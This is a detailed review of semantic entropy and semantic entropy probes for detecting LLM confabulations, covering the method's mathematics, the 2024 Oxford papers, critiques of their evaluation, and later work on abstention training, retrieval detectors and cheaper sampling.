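# Semantic Entropy Probes: How the Method Was Received, Tested and Built On

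## From sampled semantic entropy to a probe (2023 to June 2024)

A semantic entropy probe (SEP) is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activations as the model answers a question. From that single answer, it estimates how much the meaning would vary if someone asked the question again. A high estimate suggests that the model may be making the answer up. Six researchers at the University of Oxford proposed SEPs in June 2024 as a faster substitute for semantic entropy, a method that asks the question about ten times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The probe is trained on semantic entropy scores, so most of its strengths and weaknesses come from that method.

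### Hallucination and confabulation

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one, usually with some randomness. A *hallucination* is a fluent answer that is factually wrong or unsupported. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

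Those three dates are wrong and disagree with one another, which makes them *confabulations*, arbitrary hallucinations that tend to change when the question is asked again. Other errors are stable, so repeating the question won't expose them. For example, a model whose training text repeated a common misconception may give the same false claim every time.

The wording of an answer reveals little in either case. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key reference removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The researchers also measured how well hedging predicts a wrong answer, using AUROC, the score that most studies of hallucination detectors report. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly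 chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Hedging scored 0.56, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### How semantic entropy works

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Applying it directly to a model's sentences is misleading because many different sentences mean the same thing.

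Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* to deal with this, and they illustrate it with the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris", "Rome" or "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. Replacing "Rome" with "It's Paris" leaves the ordinary entropy at 0.94, although 90% of the probability is now on one meaning. Semantic entropy groups the two Paris answers before the calculation and comes to 0.33, a much better description of a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

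The procedure has three steps:

1. **Sample.** Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten, with enough randomness that the answers can differ.
2. **Group.** Put answers with the same meaning together. The test is two-way entailment: A and B share a meaning if A implies B and B implies A. A second language model makes this judgement, and it sees the question as well as the answers, since "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France.
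3. **Compute.** Work out each group's share of the probability and take the entropy of those shares.

For the last step there are two options. One is to add up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in each group. The simpler "discrete" version just counts answers. With $N$ answers in total and $n_k$ of them in group $k$, the group's share is $p_k = n_k/N$, and the semantic entropy is

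$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Say that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne:

| Meaning | Answers | Share $p_k$ | $-p_k \ln p_k$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are "Sydney", because the calculation doesn't check whether answers are correct. For the same reason, a model that says Sydney six times and Canberra three times also scores 0.90. That score applies to the question as a whole. It suggests that the model's answers are unstable, but doesn't show which of them is right.

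Grouping answers by meaning is the delicate step. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, where the answer is in an accompanying passage. On TriviaQA, with a 30-billion-parameter OPT model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83. Ten answers from the model had 3.89 distinct meanings on average for questions it got wrong, against 1.89 for questions it got right. Counting the distinct meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, so most of the signal on that dataset came from the grouping, and the entropy formula added a little.

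### The Nature paper and its limits

The journal version, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), came out in *Nature* on 19 June 2024. It kept the three steps but applied them to newer models and sentence-length answers. It also added the discrete version, which needs only a model's answers.

A less visible change concerned the formula. The 2023 estimator averaged $-\ln p_k$ over the groups with equal weight, so a group containing one stray answer counted as much as a group containing six. On the Australian example this would give 1.34 instead of 0.90. The 2024 version weights each group by its probability. In a blog post, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the authors write that the change gave much better results. (OATML is the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine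 Learning group, which Yarin Gal leads and where all of this work took place.)

The main experiment covered five question sets (trivia, Wikipedia facts, life sciences, real Google queries and school-level maths problems) and six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which makes 30 combinations. The researchers sampled ten answers per question for the entropy and one more at low randomness, whose correctness the detectors had to predict. GPT-4 did the marking against reference answers. Average AUROC came out as follows:

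| Method | How it scores an answer | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings over ten answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model sees its own sampled answers, then gives the probability that its main answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of wordings, with no grouping | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

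The last row, embedding regression, matters most for the later work. For every token it processes, a language model computes a long vector of numbers at each layer, called the *hidden state*. Llama-2-7B, the smallest LLaMA 2 model, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in such a vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, leaving the model unchanged. Embedding regression is a linear probe trained on labels that record whether the model answered correctly, so later papers would call it an *accuracy probe*. It takes very little compute to run, but Farquhar and colleagues found that it got worse when the training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, as is normal for a deployed system. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it has no training set.

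In reporting the main result, Time said the method tells correct from incorrect answers about 79% of the time. This is true when the method compares one correct answer with one incorrect answer. The share of individual answers it classifies correctly can differ from 79%, because that depends on where the user sets the threshold.

The team also tested the method on longer text. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 minor public figures, from which the researchers extracted 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. Comparing resampled paragraphs doesn't work, since one version may start with the person's family and the next with their career. So for each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, sampled new answers, and averaged the semantic entropies. This method beat both baselines they could run on GPT-4, though 21 people is a small sample.

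Some mistakes come from how the method groups answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The entailment check put these in different groups, so the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Whether a year and a full date mean the same thing depends on what the person asking wanted to know, which the method has no access to.

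The "Sydney" case already showed the larger limit, which Sebastian Farquhar described in the University of Oxford's press release, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous AI failures are confident and systematic in this way.

How much this matters depends on what share of errors are confabulations. Farquhar told Time that the share is hard to measure but probably large, since a method that catches only confabulations greatly reduced overall errors. That inference is reasonable for these tests but less secure for everyday use, because the researchers withheld the background passages that come with some of the datasets, partly to induce confabulations. When a model is given a relevant document, confabulations may make up a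 different share of its errors.

### A tenfold cost

According to the OATML post, semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer, counting both the extra samples and the comparisons between them. Ten answers make 45 possible pairs, but in practice each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing group.

Gal, the senior author, didn't think this was much of an obstacle, and in the Oxford release called the computation "a small price to pay" in situations where reliability matters. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher formerly at Oxford, agreed in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* that the method was worth the extra computation. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was more doubtful, and told Time it was very unclear how far anyone could build the method into a working chatbot.

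*Semantic Entropy Probes*, a preprint posted on 22 June, three days after the Nature paper, treated the same extra computation as the problem to solve. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) write in it that a 5-to-10-fold increase hinders practical adoption. This nearly contradicts the press release for the Nature paper, which Jannik Kossen and Gal also co-wrote, but Gal was talking about high-stakes uses. The preprint accepts that sampling may be feasible in "the most critical scenarios", but adds that almost all other queries would go unchecked.

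According to the preprint's statement of contributions, Kossen conceived the project and wrote the paper, and Jiatong Han wrote the code and ran all the experiments. Shreshth Malik, Kossen, Muhammed Razzak and Lisa Schut explored and refined the idea in a hackathon, where they collected the first positive results. Malik also made all the plots in the paper's initial version. He has been a doctoral student at OATML since 2021 and works mainly on machine learning for the sciences, with a side interest in AI risk, according to the group's profile page, *Shreshth Malik*. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), the version for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists the six authors in a different order, with Han first and Kossen second.

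### Building the probe

Semantic entropy probes need the ten samples only during training. After that, they estimate semantic entropy from the model's hidden state. For each training question, Kossen and colleagues do the following.

The researchers first had the model produce one answer greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, and stored a hidden state. They tried the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the answer, just before the special token that ends it. The prompt position is more striking because, if a probe works there, a system could decline a question before generating a single word.

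Next they sample ten more answers with more randomness and compute the discrete semantic entropy. They correctly describe each group's probability as the fraction of answers in that group, but their formula has a misprint. It divides by $K$, the number of groups, instead of $N$, the number of answers. With $K = 3$, the shares in the Australian example would become 2, 1 and 0.33, and the entropy would be −1.02, which is impossible because entropy cannot be negative. Farquhar and colleagues correctly divide by the number of sampled answers. The $K$ may be left over from the 2023 estimator, which did average over groups.

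The entropies then become labels, high or low. The authors choose the threshold $\gamma$ that makes the two resulting groups as tight as possible, by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{low}} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{\text{high}} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy for question $j$ and each bar denotes the average within a group. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. A cut between 0.3 and 1.2 leaves a total squared error of 0.24. Moving it up, to between 1.2 and 1.5, raises the error to 1.01, so the first cut wins. The choice turns out not to matter a great deal. Splitting the questions into equal halves worked almost as well.

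Finally they fit a logistic regression, the standard form of linear probe, to predict the label from the hidden state:

$$P(\text{high entropy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The authors used default settings from a common software library and about 2,000 training examples for short answers, or 1,000 for long ones. For their summary comparisons, they joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers into one vector.

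The method never requires knowing the correct answers. The training questions came from standard question sets that include them, but training the probe doesn't use them, and any collection of suitable questions would do. This is a practical advantage over accuracy probes, since correct answers are expensive to collect in specialised fields. Training still requires sampling. Ten samples for each of 2,000 questions makes 20,000 generations, and a new model needs a new probe. After that, each query takes one multiplication per number in the hidden state, which is negligible next to running the model. A probe does require access to the model's hidden states, whereas discrete semantic entropy works on any chatbot that returns text.

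### Why predict entropy instead of truth?

Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy is a better training target than correctness, even when the goal is to catch wrong answers. Semantic entropy follows from the probabilities that the model computes, so the hidden state ought to contain it. Correctness depends on facts outside the model, and the reference answers used to judge it may be noisy. As evidence, they point out that on familiar data, entropy probes predicted high or low entropy with clearly higher AUROC than accuracy probes predicted correctness.

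The paper also offers a second explanation. An accuracy probe may learn shortcuts that hold only in its training set, for instance that the model does badly in a particular field. An entropy probe might instead detect something more general, like a failure to retrieve the relevant fact. The paper leaves open which explanation is right. Both would fit its main finding, that SEPs transferred better to new datasets than accuracy probes did but still performed worse than full semantic entropy.

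The first argument is incomplete, because entropy being easier to read from hidden states doesn't make it a better guide to error. An SEP estimates entropy from a hidden state, and that estimate is then used to predict error. Both steps are imperfect, and the evidence about readability covers only the first. The second explanation could also apply to SEPs, because nothing in the training procedure stops an entropy probe from learning shortcuts.

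The second step has a limit that improving the probe cannot remove. When a model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, the training label is "low entropy", so the better the probe learns its task, the more reliably it will miss the error. An accuracy probe would be trained on the same case with the label "wrong", and could in principle learn to flag it.

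## What the 2024 paper showed, and the first responses

Kossen and colleagues tested their probes on the question sets from the Nature paper, except the maths problems: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (facts from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences) and NQ Open (real Google queries). They used Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) for short answers of about 15 characters, and Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B for full-sentence answers of about 100 characters.

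The models answered from memory, without the passages that come with some of the questions. Their accuracy ranged from 20.7% for Mistral-7B on SQuAD to 88.5% for Llama-3-70B on TriviaQA.

The paper claims that hidden states encode semantic entropy, that SEPs generalize better to new datasets than accuracy probes do, and that SEPs still perform worse than sampling. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

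### Reading entropy from a hidden state

For the claim about encoding, AUROC is instead the chance that the probe scores a random high-entropy question above a random low-entropy one, whether or not the model's answers are correct. For short answers, it was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. It was only slightly lower when the probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

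The probes worked best on later layers for short answers, but their scores more often peaked in the middle layers for full sentences. The paper attributes this to the last layers dealing mostly with the next token, which in a long sentence often has more to do with grammar than with the facts.

Probes scored very high on BioASQ when predicting Llama-2-7B's entropy, even from early layers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* gives the likely cause as yes-no questions, which only BioASQ contains in significant numbers. The answers to these questions have few possible meanings, so entropy stays fairly low even when the model is guessing. If it answers "yes" five times and "no" five times, its entropy is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69, whereas ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30. A probe can therefore score well on BioASQ by recognising the question format. If 0.69 falls below the threshold, the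 probe also learns to classify such guesses as low-entropy.

The researchers checked whether SEPs rely on shortcuts like this by giving Llama-2-7B the TriviaQA questions with and without a passage that contains the answer. The passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered true semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which clustered around 0.9 without the passage, also fell, although its training data included no prompts with passages. This is good evidence that the probe does more than recognise types of question, since the questions were the same both times. An irrelevant passage would have been a useful control, because it changes the prompt without making the question easier.

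The 26% is odd, though, because elsewhere in the paper the same model gets 64.8% on TriviaQA without passages. The prompt may be the reason, since the usual one includes five example answers and the template for this test shows none, but the paper doesn't discuss the difference.

### What a successful probe proves

Some of this success follows from how language models work. A model computes the probabilities for its next token directly from the final layer's hidden state. At the end of the prompt, that state therefore determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer. If the answer is one word long, those probabilities largely determine the semantic entropy, so the hidden state must contain information about it. It was less obvious that a simple linear classifier could extract this information, or that the method would also work at earlier layers and for whole-sentence answers.

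Kossen and colleagues go further and write that their results strongly suggest hidden states "directly capture the model's uncertainty over semantic meanings". Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a reason to be careful with such claims. A wide enough network computes so many functions of its input that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth quantity from them, even if the weights are random.

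Their experiments used vision models. In one, linear probes had to recover the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The probes explained roughly 90% of the variation in position when reading a trained network, but still 66% when reading an untrained copy. In the reverse test, the positions accounted for only 18% of the variation in the trained network's features and 2% in the untrained one's. A probe can thus be accurate about something that makes up a small part of what a network represents. Kutluozen and colleagues expect their tests to apply to language models unchanged, but they haven't run them on any.

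The narrow claim about SEPs still holds despite this, because a linear classifier does recover semantic entropy. The broader claim needs controls that Kossen and colleagues don't report. One would be to predict Llama's entropy from a different model's hidden states on the same questions. If that worked nearly as well, the probe would mostly be measuring how hard a question is for any model. The added-context test is evidence against this interpretation but doesn't rule it out, since a passage containing the answer makes a question easier for every model.

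Whether the model *uses* the information is another matter, and to find out, researchers have to change the hidden state and see what happens. Han, Kossen and colleagues, in *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, did this. They first trained linear probes with an extra penalty on the weights, so that training minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

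This technique, called $L_1$ regularisation, pushes most weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer nonzero weights. The nonzero weights identify the individual numbers in the hidden state (the "neurons") that matter most for the prediction. A very small set of neurons predicted semantic entropy as well as the full hidden state did. Intervening on these neurons changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers.

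This is the most direct evidence that the signal is related to the model's behaviour. Its strength depends on whether changing the same number of random neurons has a clearly smaller effect. The evidence is also about how much the answers vary, and making them vary less doesn't make them true. An intervention could turn ten different wrong answers into the same wrong answer ten times, which is harder to detect. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a similar gap for hallucination probes in general. The probes detected hallucinations, but steering the model with the same signal had no effect.

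### Transfer to new datasets

Someone who wants to catch hallucinations cares less about entropy than about wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues therefore also used SEPs to predict whether answers were wrong, and compared them with accuracy probes. The table gives the SEPs' AUROC minus the accuracy probes', in hundredths, averaged over the datasets with the standard error:

| Model | Answers | Same dataset as in training | New dataset |
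| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | Short | +2.8 ± 1.4 | +10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | +2.1 ± 0.8 | +9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | −0.5 ± 2.6 | +7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | +1.3 ± 0.7 | +7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | Sentence | −1.9 ± 7.5 | +2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | Sentence | −2.0 ± 2.1 | +6.2 ± 1.9 |

SEPs and accuracy probes perform about equally well on familiar data. That is already a good result for SEPs, because accuracy probes learn from the same kind of label that the test uses. On new datasets, SEPs perform better in all six rows.

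Other researchers have also found that probes trained on labels transfer badly. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2024), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes on hand-labelled hallucinations in three tasks where the model works from a given text. The probes matched or beat an expert annotator on most of the kind of data they were trained on. They did poorly on other tasks, and also when they were trained on errors that people had edited into the text and tested on errors the model had made itself. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports even worse results, with both linear probes and more elaborate detectors performing close to chance outside their training distribution. These findings support the claim that accuracy probes are fragile, but they also mean that beating one on a new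 dataset is a fairly low bar.

### How fair was the comparison?

The paper describes the transfer test in two conflicting ways. According to two figure captions, the researchers trained each probe on three datasets and tested it on the fourth. According to the main text and an appendix, they trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three. The appendix refers specifically to the averaged results, so the table above probably comes from single-dataset training.

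A probe trained only on trivia can learn shortcuts that work only for trivia, and training on a mix of three datasets makes such shortcuts less useful. If shortcuts hold accuracy probes back, those probes may gain more from a mix than semantic entropy probes do. The advantage of semantic entropy probes in the table could then shrink for anyone who trains on varied data, as a developer normally would.

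The authors also chose the layers separately for each kind of probe, taking the five neighbouring layers that did best on familiar data. For Mistral-7B, these were layers 28 to 32 for the SEP and 12 to 16 for the accuracy probe. Layers that are best on familiar data may not be best for transfer, so this choice could have hurt the accuracy probes. But it probably doesn't explain the whole result. For Llama-2-70B, the two probes used mostly the same layers, and SEPs still led by 7.9 points on short answers and 2.2 on full sentences. SEPs also generally stayed ahead when the authors plotted the results layer by layer for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

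A third difference affects only one row, full-sentence answers from Llama-2-70B. There, the researchers removed the SEP's training examples between the 55th and 80th percentiles of semantic entropy, about a quarter of the data, to give the probe a clearer picture of high and low entropy. They report a mild improvement. They left the accuracy probe's data unfiltered because filtering didn't help it, and they found filtering unnecessary for Llama-3-70B. Choosing what works best for each method is reasonable, but this row has the smallest gain, 2.2 points, and some of it may come from the filtering.

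The accuracy probes might also have transferred better with a stronger penalty on large weights, since their labels are noisier. Joining five layers of Llama-2-7B gives a probe 20,480 weights to fit on 2,000 examples, so overfitting is a real danger, and this penalty is the main protection against it. Both kinds of probe used the software's default penalty.

Finally, each average covers only four datasets. For Llama-2-7B, the gap was especially large on BioASQ, the dataset with the yes-no questions. I still expect some advantage to remain after all of these corrections, because it appears for every model, but its size is uncertain.

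### The remaining gap to sampling

SEPs, which use a single answer, did worse than sampled semantic entropy on new datasets, and for long answers they did worse on familiar datasets too. They also did worse than P(True) and naive entropy, the two other methods that draw ten extra answers. Naive entropy did better in these tests even though, unlike the semantic entropy used to train the probes, it doesn't group answers by meaning.

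Kossen and colleagues consider the gap acceptable given the difference in computation, and call SEPs the best choice for uncertainty estimates that need little computation. The most relevant rival for that claim is log likelihood, the average log probability that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. It needs only one answer, with no training or access to hidden states. Kossen and colleagues list it among their baselines but never compare SEPs with it in their written discussion of the results.

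They expect much larger training sets to narrow the gap to sampling, with inputs taken from ordinary text or written by another language model.

### Reception and abstention training

Kossen and colleagues presented the work in July 2024 at an ICML workshop called Foundation Models in the Wild. It doesn't seem to have appeared at a main conference since. Their group's website and ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning papers, list only the workshop version. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than main conferences, which may be why the conflicting descriptions of the transfer test are still in the paper.

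Press coverage included The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations*, a fair summary that mentions the performance gap between SEPs and full semantic entropy. However, it misleadingly presents SEPs as a technique for models "such as GPT-4". The researchers used GPT-4 only to mark answers, and nobody outside OpenAI could run a probe on it because the company doesn't publish the model's hidden states.

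In October 2024 the same Oxford group used semantic entropy to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to decline questions it was unsure about. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question and computed their semantic entropy. If the entropy was above a threshold, the model was trained to reply "I don't know the answer." Otherwise it was trained to repeat its usual answer. The resulting model needs neither sampling nor a probe when people use it.

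A model that declines nearly everything makes few mistakes but is useless, so the researchers scored both problems together. With $N$ questions, of which the model answers $C$ correctly and $I$ incorrectly, their accuracy-engagement distance is

$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (N - C)^2}{2N^2}}$$

A perfect model scores 0 and a model that gets everything wrong scores 1. A model that answers all 2,500 questions with 70% accuracy scores 0.30, while one that answers only ten of them with the same accuracy scores 0.71.

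They compared their method with R-Tuning, which trains a model to decline the questions it got wrong, and R-Tuning-U, which uses the entropy of the exact wordings. Lower scores are better:

| Test | Original model | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.428 |
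| Sentences, new dataset | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, new dataset | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.473 |

The paper's introduction claims a reduction in hallucination rates of up to 30.1%. That figure is the drop in AED, which measures something broader than hallucinations, from 0.521 for the weakest method in the row to 0.364. Compared with the original model, the drop is 4.2%. The results in the semantic entropy column also depend on using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to group the answers. When the smaller DeBERTa model grouped them instead, the score for sentences on familiar data was 0.411, worse than with no fine-tuning.

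The comparison with R-Tuning is the most useful part for judging SEPs because it again tests entropy labels against correctness labels, this time without a probe. Entropy labels did better in all four tests, which fits the argument that they are a better training signal. But the tests cover only one model, and Tjandra and colleagues suspect that their lightweight fine-tuning and small training sets limited the results. Like SEPs, the method misses errors that the model makes consistently, but the consequence is worse because the fine-tuning teaches the model to keep giving the same wrong answer.

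## Extensions, cheaper sampling and probes for long answers (2025)

In 2025 two small papers used or tested semantic entropy probes, while other research weakened the reasons for using them. Sampling came to take less compute, and four of the six SEP authors turned to long answers, training probes on fact-checked claims instead of entropy.

### SEPs inside a detector for retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a document collection and adds what it finds to the prompt. The model can still hallucinate by ignoring or contradicting the documents. An earlier detector, ReDeEP, looks for two causes. Attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, may copy too little from the documents. Feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model learned in training, may contribute too much.

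Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, kept this design but used SEPs for both measurements:

1. **Context score.** Wang applies a probe to the current token and to the document tokens that receive the most attention. The score is $E = (H - \mu)/\sigma$, where $H$ is the estimate for the current token, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates for the document tokens.
2. **Knowledge score.** The probe reads the hidden state before and after a feed-forward layer. The score $P$ is the absolute difference between the two estimates.
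3. **Combination.** The hallucination score is $\sum \alpha P - \sum \beta E$, summed over selected layers and heads, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ chosen for each model and dataset.

Semantic entropy at the end of a prompt or an answer describes how much the model's answers would vary, but its meaning at a word in the middle of a retrieved document is unclear. Wang's scores may be useful features without measuring semantic entropy.

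Wang tested the detector on three models of about 7 billion parameters each and two datasets of retrieval-based answers. Its average AUROC was 0.746, compared with 0.734 for ReDeEP and 0.690 for SEPs alone. Wang claims accuracy gains of more than 3% over ReDeEP and more than 10% over SEPs, but the changes in the results table range from −1.2 to +2.8 percentage points over ReDeEP and from 4.8 to 15.9 points over SEPs. The ReDeEP baseline is also inconsistent. In a separate table, ReDeEP's two original scores average only 0.700, which would make the improvement look much larger.

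In a side experiment, Wang ran two Llama models with and without retrieved documents, and the accuracy of the SEPs changed by less than one point. The accuracy of five other methods changed by 2 to 13 points, and accuracy probes got worse on both models when documents were present. But SEPs were not always the most accurate method. With documents, plain token entropy reached 78.6% accuracy on Llama 2, compared with 71.9% for the SEP.

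Wang also writes that SEPs sacrifice "only about 10% of precision" and cites two papers. One is the 2023 paper that introduced semantic entropy, which came out more than a year before SEPs existed and so cannot be the source. The other is the SEP paper, but Kossen and colleagues scored their probes by AUROC, not precision, and the results varied widely with the model and dataset. Neither paper supports a fixed 10% loss as a finding about SEPs.

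### A test on a very small model

Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Shed-Hd*, compared SEPs directly with their own detector, ShED-HD, which is meant for phones and other small devices. At each step of an answer, ShED-HD takes the entropy of the model's 100 most probable next tokens instead of reading hidden states. A small neural network with about 650,000 parameters then classifies the resulting sequence of up to 64 numbers. The idea is that the pattern of uncertainty over a whole answer contains more information than the hidden state at one token.

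The researchers tested it on Llama-3.2-1B with TriviaQA, BioASQ and a set of Jeopardy questions. They scored the detectors by macro-F1, which balances missed hallucinations against false alarms at a fixed threshold. These are the averages over the three datasets:

| Method | Same dataset as in training | New dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShED-HD | 0.690 | 0.666 |
| Accuracy probe | 0.693 | 0.614 |
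| SEP | 0.635 | 0.576 |
| Sampled semantic entropy | 0.674 | 0.674 |

Accuracy probes beat SEPs on every dataset in both settings, whereas SEPs had transferred better in the 2024 tests. SEPs' scores dropped slightly less than accuracy probes' scores on new data, but they started lower.

The choice of metric may explain part of this. An accuracy probe learns a threshold between right and wrong answers, while an SEP learns one between high and low entropy. This model got 58% to 67% of the test questions wrong, so a threshold suited to entropy could miss many errors even if the probe ranks the answers well. Those misses would not have lowered the SEPs' AUROC.

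The training labels may also have been poor. Vathul and colleagues sampled only three answers per training question, so the entropy could take only three values: 0, 0.64 and 1.10. Their paper also repeats the misprinted formula from the SEP paper, so the labels may contain errors. The result is a reason to doubt SEPs on very small models, but it's weak evidence about larger ones.

### Cheaper sampling

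SEPs exist because generating ten samples per question takes a lot of compute, so any method that needs fewer samples weakens the case for them. Three Spotify researchers, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), proposed one such method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, a new way to calculate entropy from a few answers.

Suppose that a model answers "Canberra" twice in two attempts. The usual formula gives an entropy of 0, as if two answers were enough to rule out every other meaning. A Bayesian estimator instead starts with a belief about how probability might be spread over the possible meanings, and updates it with each answer. If there are $K$ possible meanings and $c_j$ of the $N$ answers have meaning $j$, the expected share of that meaning is

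$$\frac{c_j + \alpha}{N + K\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the initial belief. With $K = 3$ and $\alpha = 1$, Canberra's expected share is 3/5, and the expected entropy works out at 0.78. More matching answers would bring it down towards 0.

The full method adds three things. It learns from 200 training questions how many meanings to expect. It uses the probability that the model gave to each sampled answer, because a meaning must be at least as probable as the answers seen to express it. If one answer alone has a probability of 0.95, the entropy has to be small. Finally, the method keeps sampling only until its estimate is precise enough, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones. (The paper prints the inequality for this stopping rule the wrong way round.)

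Ciosek and colleagues tested their method with three models on four question sets. With two samples per question, its average AUROC was 0.749, against 0.677 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the scores were closer, at 0.781 and 0.765. According to the abstract of the journal version of *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, the adaptive method needs 53% of the samples that Farquhar and colleagues used to reach the same detection quality. The figure in the preprint is 59%. These percentages correspond to about five or six samples instead of ten.

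Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a similar saving of about 50% at low budgets in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, which uses another adaptive Bayesian method.

This narrows the gap in compute but doesn't close it, since an SEP needs no extra answers. The Bayesian estimator can work with a single sample, but in these tests that sample was generated in addition to the answer being checked, which roughly doubled the compute used for generation. Its advantage over SEPs is that it needs only token probabilities, not hidden states. Ciosek and colleagues cite SEPs without comparing against them, and note that the two ideas could be combined. One way would be to use the better estimates as training labels for probes.

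### What ten samples miss

Those labels matter because ten answers often don't reveal every meaning a model might produce. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that small samples gave discrete semantic entropy values that were too low on average, compared with an estimate from 100 answers that they treated as the truth.

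This is because the number of sampled answers limits the measured entropy. Ten answers cannot give a value above 2.30, however many meanings the model could produce, while 100 answers can give up to 4.61.

To correct for this, McCabe and colleagues borrow from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. The clue is the number of species seen exactly once. If $f_1$ meanings appear once among $N$ answers, the estimated coverage is $C = 1 - f_1/N$, and the corrected entropy is

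$$H = -\sum_k \frac{C p_k \ln(C p_k)}{1 - (1 - C p_k)^N}$$

In the earlier example of six answers for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne, only Melbourne appears once, so coverage is 0.9 and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06. McCabe and colleagues also refine the coverage estimate by measuring how strongly the answers entail one another. Their version was closer to the 100-answer value than the standard formula was for all five models and four datasets, and it was better at flagging wrong answers.

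They cite SEPs but don't test them, so any effect on SEP labels is an inference. Much of the bias should be harmless, because SEPs learn only whether entropy is high or low. If every estimate were too low by the same amount, the threshold would drop equally and the labels wouldn't change. Questions with very high entropy would usually still be labelled high, even when ten samples badly underestimate it.

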